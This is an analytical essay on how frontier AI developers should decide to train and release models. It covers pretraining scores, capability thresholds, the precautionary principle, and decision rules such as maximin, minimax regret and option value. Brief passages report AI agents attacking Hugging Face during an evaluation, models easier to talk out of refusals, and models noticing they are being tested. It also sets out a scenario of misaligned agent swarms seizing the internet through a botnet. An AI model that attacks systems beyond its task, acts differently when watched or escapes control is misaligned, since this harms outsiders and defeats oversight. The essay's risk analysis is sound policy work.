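# Caution and Humility in Decisions to Train and Release Frontier AI

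## What caution and humility mean for an AI developer

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability yet reached. A few companies build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Every few months, each company has to decide whether to train a stronger model, whether to deploy it, and who can use it. The models now write software and find security flaws well enough that a bad decision could hurt people far outside the company. They also improve faster than researchers can study them, so companies have to decide without some of the evidence they would like. Caution and humility are two standards for deciding well under these conditions.

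### How developers build and release a model

The developer starts with pretraining, in which it trains a large neural network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a vast body of text and code. The network's behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct continuation slightly more probable. Developers track progress with log-perplexity, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower log-perplexity means better predictions.

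Particular abilities appear in the network as the score falls, without anyone writing them in. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, stressed that it was not obvious beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* (2026) gives his figures: GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation at about 0.99, GPT-4 could use step-by-step reasoning productively at about 0.91, and below 0.8 OpenAI saw what it regards as transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics.

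A pretrained network only continues text. To turn it into a useful assistant or agent (a system that carries out many-step tasks with tools), developers train it further, above all with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and the algorithm makes whatever led to a high score more likely next time. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI's pretraining score barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He concluded that nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from later training and from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. If he is right, a developer that assesses the risks only before pretraining does so too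 early, because much of a model's ability can come from later training.

Staff then run a capability evaluation to try to find out what the model can do, mostly in areas where ability could cause severe harm. They compare the results with capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards or a halt. Employees may well be using the model by then. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI in describing this process for GPT-6.2 Astra, a model from November 2026. OpenAI was using the model internally under various controls. It judged that the model met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry. The model was also the first OpenAI has released to outsiders that met the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Testers found that it had become easier to talk the model out of its refusals, and OpenAI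 adjusted them. It released the model with what it described as its strongest safeguards yet.

Along this path the developer has five decisions to make:

1. Start training. The company commits computing power, and from then on a set of weights exists that someone could steal.
2. Use the model internally. Employees and their agents work with it, often on the next model, and outsiders may not know that it exists.
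3. Release it to some. Chosen customers or testers reach the model through the developer's servers, so the developer can watch what they do and cut them off.
4. Release it to all. The developer can still tighten its filters or withdraw the model, but not undo what people have already done with it.
5. Publish the weights. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model, retrain it or remove its refusals, and no one can call the copies back.

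Many models never reach the last of these, and a developer can stop or turn back at any of the others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) states that people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy the company's systems, even though agents now do much of the work between those decisions.

### Caution as a rule, humility as a stance

Acting cautiously means accepting a loss now to avoid a worse outcome that may or may not happen. A developer that spends two more months on tests gives up revenue and perhaps its lead, and its customers go without any benefit the model would have brought them in that time. Holding back a model is not cautious if the developer loses nothing by it, for example because nobody wanted to buy the model.

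A developer that is humble about its own judgment accepts that its tests may have missed something, that its forecasts may be off, and that its staff have reasons to see what they hope to see. It also lets people it does not control look for its mistakes. This is harder, since admitting that one could be wrong takes almost no effort. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on every frontier company to give outside evaluators ongoing access close to an employee's, so that they could check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. He committed Anthropic to giving this access whether or not other companies do.

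Neither caution nor humility requires pessimism. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, yet in the same essay he asks for slower gains in capability. Someone convinced that disaster will come whatever anyone does has no reason to pay for another month of testing.

Caution differs from risk aversion. In decision theory, a risk-averse person prefers a safer option even where a riskier one has the same or a somewhat better average result. Someone with no risk aversion may still have good reason to be cautious. In an invented example, releasing a model today brings a benefit of 100 and carries a probability *p* = 0.01 of a loss *L* = 2,000, so the average result is 100 − 20 = 80. Two months of testing would reduce the benefit by *c* = 4 and prevent a share *r* = 0.5 of the possible failures, making the average 96 − 10 = 86. A developer that cares only about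 the average should test first, as it should whenever *p* × *L* × *r* is greater than *c*. With *p* = 0.001, *p* × *L* × *r* falls to 1, and the same developer should release at once.

A cautious developer can do this calculation and act on it, but a humble one will also ask how it arrived at 0.01 rather than 0.001, and whether an outsider with the same evidence would have reached the same estimate. Disagreements about frontier models are often about this estimate.

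Delay is not caution either unless the time is put to use. Amodei makes this point against the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in large training runs. He argues that the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively, so researchers would have had little to study. Today's models would give them plenty, and he believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment (getting models to do what their developers intend) could greatly reduce the risk. His argument about 2023 seems weaker when applied to legislation than to laboratory research. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he observes that Congress can take several years to act and worries that current efforts are at least a year behind the technology. If a legislature had used a pause in 2023 to start work, it might be less far behind now, although Amodei would answer that nobody then knew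 what to legislate about.

A developer can be cautious without being humble. A company might shelve a model for a year because its founders are certain that it is dangerous, and show the test results to nobody. If the founders have misread the tests, the public loses a year of benefits and nobody else can point out the mistake. The same certainty may lead them to release the next model too soon.

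The opposite case is a developer that publishes its data, says openly where it could be wrong, and releases its models on schedule. OpenAI came fairly close to this in late 2026. It published its pretraining scores even though they help competitors. Pachocki expects more new abilities as the scores fall further, but he admitted that the company can't predict which ones, and that its tests may not cover them. The company still released GPT-6.2 Astra. Its humility was easier to see than its caution, though it would be unfair to call the release reckless, given the added safeguards and Pachocki's call for limits that all developers would share.

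Caution and humility sometimes conflict. Anthropic showed humility by giving METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, extensive access to its internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic then removed from the published version most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. That reason is cautious and may be sound, but the removal leaves the public unable to check the evaluators' work.

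Humility is not always a reason for restraint. By Amodei's account, Anthropic could not tell in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. It concluded that detailed rules might impose pointless duties and miss the real dangers, so it supported disclosure requirements instead.

### Why speed matters in itself

Tests and safeguards take time to design and run, and institutions take even longer. If models improve too quickly for all three to catch up between one model and the next, the gap between what a model can do and what people know about it widens, even when no single model is especially dangerous. The problem gets worse once models help to build their successors. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes how a stronger model does more of the research, so the next one arrives sooner, and each round leaves less time to verify that a model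 is safe before it starts work on its successor. Pachocki expects AI to speed up safety research too, but he thinks the help is unlikely to match the full acceleration that pretraining could see.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, tracks AI progress by combining results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without long reasoning. OpenAI's internal version of the index gives a rate of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The trend is more certain than any single score. Epoch's estimate for Claude Fable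 5, released in June 2026, is 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8 that includes the estimates for several rival models.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, in hours of human expert work, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. In January, METR (2026) estimated that this horizon doubled every 196.5 days over the whole series, and every 130.8 days counting only models since 2023. If a thorough study of a new model takes half a year, then by the time it comes out the best models can handle tasks about 1.9 times as long as when it began at the slower rate, or 2.6 times as long at the faster rate.

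These rates seem more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, whereas a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks, a bias that could affect the doubling time as well as the horizons.

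METR's evaluators estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. They attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but were quite unsure of that number. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports their warnings that easily checked tasks may exaggerate the real gain and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

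Results from everyday work are more mixed. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update estimated that its agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks of two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for serving models to users. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam takes such data as evidence that the famous trend lines are misleading. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and that at an 80% success rate, the length of real task OpenAI's agents could handle grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. METR's own staff see part of the same problem. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*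 that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. When METR employees had models design new AI evaluations, they judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Naam's objection is a good argument against forecasts of imminent superintelligence, but it is weaker evidence that developers have time to spare, since success on OpenAI's own messy tasks still doubled in seven months. It is still unclear how much faster progress has become and how far it extends to work that requires judgment.

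### What a cautious developer has to answer

Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He had in mind the agents that attacked the company Hugging Face during an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026, which did little economic harm.

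A developer needs to estimate the probability of the harm it is worried about, at least as a range, to do the calculation above. If it cannot say whether the chance is one in ten or one in ten thousand, it cannot say how much testing is worth paying for.

How a developer should treat a flaw in a model depends partly on whether the next step can be reversed. A flaw in a model that the company can switch off calls for different treatment from the same flaw in a model whose weights are about to go online. Internal use is harder to classify because the developer can stop it at any time, but by then the model may have written part of its successor.

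The answers so far are uncertain. Test results are less reliable if a model can tell that it is being tested, and OpenAI found more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. The width of METR's range, 1.3 to 3, is useful for planning because it shows that a plan should work at more than the low end.

At present, the decision to train and release a model rests mostly with the company that stands to profit from it. OpenAI wrote that whether and how to proceed with rapid self-improvement must depend on informed democratic choices as well as on keeping human control. Amodei would go further. He wants qualified outsiders to test the largest models for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and he wants the government to be able to block deployment if the results are bad enough. He models this on the regulation of aircraft. Because the government's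 power would apply to deployment, the developer would still decide whether to start training.

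## The precautionary principle and other rules for deciding under uncertainty

A developer that can estimate the probability of a disaster can work out how much testing is worth paying for, but often it has no estimate that an outsider would accept. Regulators of chemicals and medicines faced this problem long before AI developers did. They responded with the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which scientific uncertainty about a serious harm does not justify inaction. Decision theorists have also proposed rules that need no probabilities. These rules can lead to different decisions about the same model on the same evidence.

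### The weak form and the strong form

German environmental policy was already based on a precautionary principle, the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, in the mid-1970s. Its supporters could point to cases like asbestos. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* recounts that regulators disregarded the danger because nobody had proved that asbestos caused lung disease, and that by the time the proof came, it was too late to prevent much of the damage.

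The best-known wording of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Governments agreed that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This weak form of the principle rules out one excuse for inaction but doesn't specify what a government should do. A developer that accepted it could no longer skip a cheap misuse filter just because nobody had proved that the model helps people build weapons, but it could still reject a filter that cost more than it was worth.

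In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists met at Wingspread in Wisconsin and went further. Their *Wingspread Statement* calls for precautions against any threat of harm to health or the environment, whether or not the harm would be serious or irreversible. It also places the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity, which makes it a strong form of the precautionary principle.

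The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. If critics bear it, the activity goes ahead until they show that it is harmful, but if the proponent bears it, the activity waits until it is shown to be safe. Neither side has to reach certainty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as a common misconception that a proponent must prove absolute safety, since the proof only has to reach some threshold. A strict regulator and a lax one could both put the burden on the developer and still reach opposite decisions, because they require different amounts of evidence.

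The burden of proof also affects how much anyone learns about the risks. A company that has to show its product is safe has a reason to test it, while one that can sell until somebody proves harm may prefer not to. In the United States, drug companies have to test a new medicine in the laboratory and on people before the Food and Drug Administration will approve it. The legal scholar Arcuri would split the burden, requiring some evidence of serious harm from those who want to restrict an activity and information about the activity from those who want to pursue it.

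The precautionary principle involves a choice between two kinds of error. Scientists usually take more care to avoid reporting an effect that doesn't exist than to avoid missing one that does. For a regulator, missing a real danger can be much worse than a false alarm, so some defenders of the principle want regulators to give more weight to evidence of harm than to evidence of safety. Critics reply that anyone who does this for long will end up with distorted beliefs.

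Toxicologists take a dose that proved acceptable in animals and divide it by a safety factor, usually 100, to get an acceptable dose for humans. Until they know more, they act as though people might be a hundred times as sensitive as the animals, without having to believe that they are. A developer could likewise apply strict safeguards to a model without claiming that the model is dangerous.

### Harm, knowledge and remedy

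Any version of the precautionary principle has a harm condition (how bad the possible outcome has to be), a knowledge condition (how much evidence for it there has to be), and a remedy (what to do about it). The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, calls these three the "tripod" and treats all of them as adjustable. One version would ban any activity that might cause irreversible harm. Another would require only a substitute, where a feasible one exists, once there is some scientific evidence of such harm. A developer could easily satisfy the second version while violating the first.

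In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein reports that his colleague Richard Stewart distinguished four versions of the principle. The right-hand column applies each version to an invented case, a model that might help people make biological weapons.

| Version | Rule | Applied to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Nonpreclusion | Uncertainty does not rule out regulation | A regulator may require filters before anyone has misused the model |
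| Margin of safety | Keep the activity below the level at which harm has appeared | The developer releases only models clearly weaker than those that worried testers |
| Best available technology | Use the best protection unless the risk is negligible | The developer installs the best filters known |
| Prohibitory | Ban the activity unless the risk is negligible | The developer does not release the model |

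The knowledge condition is the hardest of the three to get right. If any possibility of harm were enough, the condition would always be met, since almost anything could end in disaster, including a safety measure. Hopster observes that scholars who agree on little else about the principle agree that the harm must be a realistic possibility. For the philosopher David Resnik, this means there must be scientific arguments for taking the harm seriously, such as a precedent, an analogy or a known mechanism. He adds that a plausible threat can still be very improbable.

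Amodei's fear of a swarm of agents taking over the internet would probably pass this test. The attack on Hugging Face is a small-scale precedent, but it doesn't help us estimate how likely such a takeover is.

Sunstein suggests matching the remedy to the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify more research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify a duty to inform the public, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. This seems sensible for AI too, but it assumes that the evidence builds up in stages with time to respond to each, and the evidence about a model may go from the first stage to the last in one training run.

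### When the precaution is itself a risk

Sunstein accepts the weak form, which he calls a truism. He thinks it is useful mainly against people who demand certainty before acting. In a poll in the late 1990s, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until they were sure it was a problem.

He criticizes the strong form, which he takes to require regulation of any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even where the evidence is speculative and the cost high. He objects that this rule forbids every option, including doing nothing. Long trials of new medicines protect some patients from bad drugs but deprive others of good ones. A country that bans nuclear power will probably burn more coal. If asbestos is banned, manufacturers turn to substitutes, some of which also cause cancer.

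Sunstein's most detailed case is arsenic in American drinking water. Cutting the limit from 50 to 10 parts per billion would cost over 200 million dollars a year and might save as few as five lives annually or more than a hundred. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency also worried that the cost would force some water companies to close and that their customers would dig private wells, which often contain more arsenic. A rule that required regulators to prevent every possible harm would therefore forbid both lowering the limit and keeping it.

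The same problem arises with a model that is good at finding security flaws. Attackers might use it if the developer releases it, but if the developer holds it back, some of the people who would have used it to repair their software might suffer attacks they could have prevented.

Sunstein argues that many people think the strong form gives clear advice because they see only some of the risks. They mind a loss more than they miss an equal gain. They fear what comes easily to mind, pay little attention to how likely it is, and overlook the side effects of the remedy. This may well be true of the public, but inside an AI company the same biases could favor going ahead, because delay reduces revenue visible in the accounts, while the harm it might prevent is still hypothetical.

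Critics say that the weak form of the precautionary principle is trivial and the strong form is incoherent, which Steel calls the dilemma objection. The charge of incoherence succeeds against a rule that treats any possible harm as enough to require precaution. It is less damaging to a rule with demanding harm and knowledge conditions, since many safety measures carry no risk that would meet both.

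### Versions that try to escape the objection

In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), Sunstein defends special precautions against the worst case when catastrophe is possible. He gives three reasons: people sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe, politicians put off measures with immediate costs and much later benefits, and some dangers have no known probability. For irreversible harms, he proposes a separate principle in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), under which regulators pay to keep the option of preventing the harm later.

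His third ground relies on a distinction that the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921. Under risk, people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, while under what is now called Knightian uncertainty, they know the outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. A common proposal for such cases is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates it with a choice between two offers. Under the first you either receive 100 dollars or get shot. Under the second you either receive 50 dollars or get a slap on the wrist. With no idea of the odds, most people would surely take the second. Gardiner does not recommend maximin in general. Building on the political philosopher John Rawls, he would apply it only under four conditions:

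1. The decision-maker has no reliable probabilities.
2. The decision-maker cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. All the outcomes are realistic.

Steel objects that these conditions make the choice too easy. When they all hold, several rules that usually conflict would agree, so such cases don't help us decide which rule to follow when a condition fails. *There is no core to precaution*, another reply to Gardiner, goes further and argues that no single rule or formula can capture precaution.

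Sunstein returned to the subject in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), where he applies maximin to AI and finds that Gardiner's second condition fails, because eliminating the worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. This argument against giving up AI altogether is hard to answer, but developers rarely face that choice. They more often decide whether to test for another six weeks, or whether to restrict a model's most dangerous functions to vetted users. These precautions give up much less, so the second condition may well hold.

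Sunstein also warns that maximin can ruin those who apply it everywhere. Suppose a society faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability and as many lesser dangers with known probabilities ranging from 1% to 90%. If it spends everything on preventing one of the catastrophes, it has nothing left for a serious harm with a 90% chance of happening. He would therefore ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much people give up by avoiding it. Both questions often have rough answers even when nobody knows the probabilities.

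His conclusion supports precaution more than his earlier article might suggest. He considers strong protective measures reasonable when a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and it would be imprudent to wait and learn more, and he includes AI among his examples. He is willing to accept that people may take too many precautions as a result.

Steel's solution is to require that a precaution be proportional to the threat, which for him involves two tests. Consistency means that the version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means that, among the precautions that pass the first test, the less costly one should be preferred. He also insists that nobody should use cost comparisons as an excuse for endless delay.

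Steel would choose a version of the precautionary principle by first setting a safety target and then looking for the least demanding knowledge condition that gives consistent advice. Suppose a developer wants to prevent mass-casualty attacks. The rule "restrict the model if it might contribute to one" gives inconsistent advice, because the restriction might also contribute to one, for instance by slowing work on a vaccine. The developer then tries a stricter condition, such as test results in which the model gave novices substantial help with a dangerous pathogen. If the developer has such results and no comparable evidence that restricting the model's answers would lead to mass deaths, it can restrict those answers without contradicting itself.

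A long halt to all AI development would be harder to justify under this test. If Amodei is right that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, a halt could also lead to a very large number of deaths by delaying those cures. Supporters of a halt would have to show that the evidence for an AI catastrophe is better than the evidence for the cures. Steel's rule requires both sides to count the possible deaths from a catastrophe and from delayed cures, but it does not settle which evidence is better.

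### The case for permission by default

Some critics would replace the precautionary principle with a presumption in favour of new technology. The philosopher Max More put forward the proactionary principle in 2004. He regards the freedom to innovate as vital to humanity, and he wants decision-makers to weigh the losses from restrictions and missed opportunities as fully as the harms of a technology. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, defends "permissionless innovation". He would let people try new technologies by default and put the burden of proof back on critics, who would have to make a compelling case that serious harm will follow.

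There are good arguments for this view. Nobody can list all the uses and faults of a new technology in advance, and people often discover both by trying it. Regulators hear from the victims of a bad product they approved, but not from the people a delayed product would have saved, who usually never know it. Some past cases also support the view. *Precaution (Of A Sort) Without Principle*, from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, lists air bags, blood transfusions and MRI scans among the technologies that brought new risks while reducing far more serious ones.

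Steel examined cases that critics had cited as excessive precaution and found that in many of them the authorities had imposed no regulation at all. Where they had acted, the measures were mostly minor and easy to reverse, such as a warning label on products containing saccharin. But delays in dealing with real hazards often led to serious and lasting harm. He blames the delays on an imbalance of power, in which an influential group gains now and the harm is uncertain or falls on people far away or in the future. AI developers fit this description fairly well.

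Neither record is a safe guide to frontier models, because no technology on either list improved every few months or helped to build its successors. Permitting a technology by default also assumes that the damage can be repaired afterwards. That is fair for a chatbot that its developer can change or withdraw, but not for a model whose weights anyone can download.

The American Enterprise Institute is a free-market think tank. Its paper *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) traces the European Union's AI Act to the precautionary principle. The Act sorts AI applications by their anticipated risk and requires testing and approval for the high-risk ones. According to the paper, legislators built such frameworks for older "big data" systems, and the frameworks suit large language models badly. The paper recommends rules for specific applications instead of one general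 framework.

An older system that scored loan applications had one purpose, so a regulator could ask what would happen if it failed. A language model is harder to class by risk because the same model may write poems, check contracts and answer questions about viruses. Classing it by its most dangerous use would burden millions of harmless users, but a regulator who looked only at its typical use would miss the danger. Rules for a single field, such as medicine or lending, can draw on what is already known about that field.

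Rules for applications would still leave a large gap, because some harms do not depend on any particular product. A thief who copies a model's weights can use the model without an approved application, and so can a company that runs agents internally. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, when no customer was involved. Rules for applications seem a good way to deal with most of what these models do, but someone would still have to assess the model itself for these other harms.

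### One decision under three rules

Suppose a developer can release a model fully, release it to a limited group or hold it back. The model is either safe or dangerous, and the developer puts the chance of danger at 3%. The payoffs in this invented example are in arbitrary units and include effects on the public.

| Option | If safe | If dangerous | Average at 3% | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
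| Full release | 10 | −100 | 6.7 | 100 |
| Limited release | 6 | −8 | 5.58 | 8 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The expected value of an option is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. For full release this is 0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 100 = 6.7, the highest of the three, so the developer should release the model to everyone.

Maximin ignores the 3% and looks only at the worst payoffs, which are −100, −8 and 0. The developer holds the model back.

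Under the third rule, minimax regret, an option's regret is the gap between its payoff and the best payoff available in the same circumstances. If the model is safe, holding it back yields 10 less than full release. If the model is dangerous, limited release yields 8 less than holding it back. The developer chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest, which is limited release.

Maximin would lead to the same choice even if full release were worth 10 million instead of 10. That choice also depends heavily on the zeros in the bottom row. Suppose that without the model, software companies would leave flaws unrepaired, causing harm of 10 whether or not the model is safe. The worst result of holding would then be −10, and limited release would be the maximin choice. This illustrates Sunstein's objection that the cautious choice depends on whether anyone has counted the harm of doing nothing.

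The economists Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret to maximin because it gives some weight to lost benefits. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson disagrees because he takes precaution to mean avoiding the worst outcome. Minimax regret is also odd in that removing an option the developer was not going to choose can change which option it should choose. If the board rules out full release, the regret from holding a safe model falls from 10 to 6, because the best remaining option is worth only 6. The largest regret from limited release is still 8, so the developer should now hold the model back.

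Expected value has neither of these faults, but the best option under it depends on the probability of danger and the estimated damage. If *p* is the chance of danger, full release is worth 10 − 110*p* on average and limited release 6 − 14*p*. The two are equal at *p* = 4/96, or about 4.2%. Full release is best below that point, limited release is best from there to about 43%, and holding is best above 43%. With a loss of 200 instead of 100, the switch from full to limited release comes at about 2%, so limited release would be better at the developer's 3%.

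Probably no one could tell a 3% risk from a 5% risk here. Even if danger could be measured like a factory's defect rate, separating the two rates with the usual statistical confidence would take more than 500 comparable models, and no developer has that many.

Within that range, a mistake does little damage. At 3%, a developer that chooses limited release loses 1.12 on average compared with full release. At 5%, one that chooses full release loses 0.8 compared with limited release. But if the true figure is 20%, full release is worth −12 and limited release 3.2. Choosing limited release never loses more than 4 on average compared with full release, even if the model is certain to be safe. It is therefore much more useful to rule out 20% than to determine whether the figure is 3% or 5%.

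Sunstein calls this situation "bounded uncertainty", meaning that people know a probability lies within a range but know nothing about where. His example is a catastrophe with a probability between 1% and 5%. With the payoffs above, holding the model back would be the worst choice anywhere in that range, so the developer can reject it without a better estimate. But knowing the range is not enough to choose between full and limited release.

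A developer could assume the least favourable probability of harm, 5%, and choose limited release. Another could accept 3% as exact and still choose limited release because it is risk-averse. Sunstein notes that most people would rather lose 20 dollars for certain than run a 1% risk of losing 1,980, although the risk costs slightly less on average. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes these two reasons for pessimism. Better tests might persuade the first developer to release the model fully, but they would not persuade the second, which already accepts the estimate.

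If the developer does neither, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof, because neither the developer nor its critics can show which side of 4.2% the chance of danger is on. The release stays limited if the developer has to show that the chance is below 4.2%, but everyone gets the model if the critics have to show that it is above. A developer that assigns the burden after seeing the test results can therefore choose the outcome it prefers.

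## When waiting is worth its cost

A developer that cannot tell whether the chance of danger is 3% or 5% can hold the model back for two months, try to find out more, and then choose between full release, limited release and shelving it. Under Sunstein's principle for irreversible harms, regulators should accept some loss to keep this kind of option open. How far this justifies waiting depends on what would be lost during the delay and what anyone is likely to learn from it.

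### Keeping an option open

The economists Arrow and Fisher studied irreversible decisions, such as whether to develop wild land, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). A government that builds on the land cannot restore the wilderness, but if it leaves the land alone it can still build later, when it may know more about what the wilderness is worth. Leaving the land alone therefore has an additional value, which a planner misses by comparing only the average costs and benefits of building today. Arrow and Fisher called this quasi-option value, and writers on investment speak of the option value of waiting.

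Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result for a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are not risk-averse. An irreversible act therefore has to be better than both doing nothing and deciding later with more evidence. Ben Bernanke applied the same idea to business in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980), arguing that a firm should invest only when the cost of deferring the project exceeds the value of the information it would gain by waiting.

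According to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, this extra value exists only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. The argument holds most reliably for all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to publish a model's weights. For choices of degree, such as how much computing power to commit, the prospect of learning can sometimes justify committing more now. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for holding back applies more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very reluctant to consume less at one time in return for more at another.

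In the earlier example, full release was worth 10 if the model was safe and −100 if it was dangerous, so with a 3% chance of danger it was worth 6.7 on average. Suppose that waiting two months lowers the value of releasing a safe model from 10 to 8. The developer tests the model during the wait, then shelves it if the test finds danger and releases it otherwise. For now, assume that the test never gives a false alarm.

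| Choice | Average result |
|---|---:|
| Release now | 6.7 |
| Wait for a test that catches every dangerous model | 7.76 |
| Wait for a test that catches 80% | 7.16 |
| Wait for a test that catches 50% | 6.26 |
| Wait for a test that catches none | 4.76 |

The developer loses the 2 only if the model is safe, so the average loss from waiting is 0.97 × 2 = 1.94. A perfect test prevents an average loss of 0.03 × 100 = 3, so waiting is better if the test catches more than 1.94/3, or about 65%, of dangerous models.

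False alarms make the requirement stricter. If the developer shelves every model that fails, a test that catches 80% of dangerous models is worth the wait only if it wrongly fails fewer than about 6% of safe ones. Even a perfect test is not worth the wait if the loss from delay exceeds about 3.1, so waiting another two months would not be worthwhile for this developer. If the chance of danger is below about 2%, even a perfect test does not justify a two-month wait.

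The developer can also use the time to build safeguards. Suppose it learns nothing about the model but develops filters that would reduce the loss from 100 to 20. Waiting is then worth 7.76 − 0.6 = 7.16, as much as with a test that catches 80% of dangerous models. If the developer neither learns nor builds anything, waiting is worth only 4.76, because the risk is unchanged and two months of the benefit are lost. A proposal to delay a model should therefore name the test or safeguard that the delay is for.

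### Learning before release and learning from use

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this "independent learning". The assumption is plausible for a wilderness, whose value people can study before it is developed, but much less so for an AI model. Before release, a laboratory can test whether a model will explain how to grow a pathogen, but it can hardly find out how millions of students will use the model for homework or what new frauds people will invent with it.

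If people discover a harm only by using a model, withholding the model delays the discovery as well as the harm. This is the main argument for iterative deployment, in which a developer releases a series of models and uses what it learns from each one to improve the next. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) considers this issue for AI as a whole.

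Iterative deployment works best where the developer can undo the release. Suppose that in the example it could withdraw a dangerous model quickly enough to limit the loss to 10. Releasing the model now would then be worth 9.7 − 0.3 = 9.4, more than waiting for a perfect test, and this holds as long as withdrawal keeps the loss below about 65. For a chatbot that gives bad tax advice, this is a good argument for going ahead. But the argument fails if the first sign of danger is the catastrophe itself, or if the developer has published the weights and can no longer withdraw the model.

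A developer may also be unable to undo a release even though it can switch the model off. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) gives the example of language models in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove once they are in use, even if they clearly harm learning. If one developer withdrew its model, pupils and teachers would presumably move to another company's.

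The effects of delay can also be irreversible. A developer that waits may lose its lead to a less careful rival, along with much of its influence over what happens next. Some of the people the model would have helped may also suffer lasting harm in the meantime. In the example, the 2 has to include all these losses. A developer that counts only its lost sales will wait longer than is best for the public. But if it also ignores the harm a release could do to outsiders, it may release too early instead.

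### Models of a risky technology

Acemoglu and Lensman studied how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that raises growth but could prove disastrous. In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology is dangerous, disaster strikes at a random time, and the damage is proportional to how capable the technology is by then. Some sectors that have switched can no longer go back. A planner who cares only about the average outcome decides when each sector should switch.

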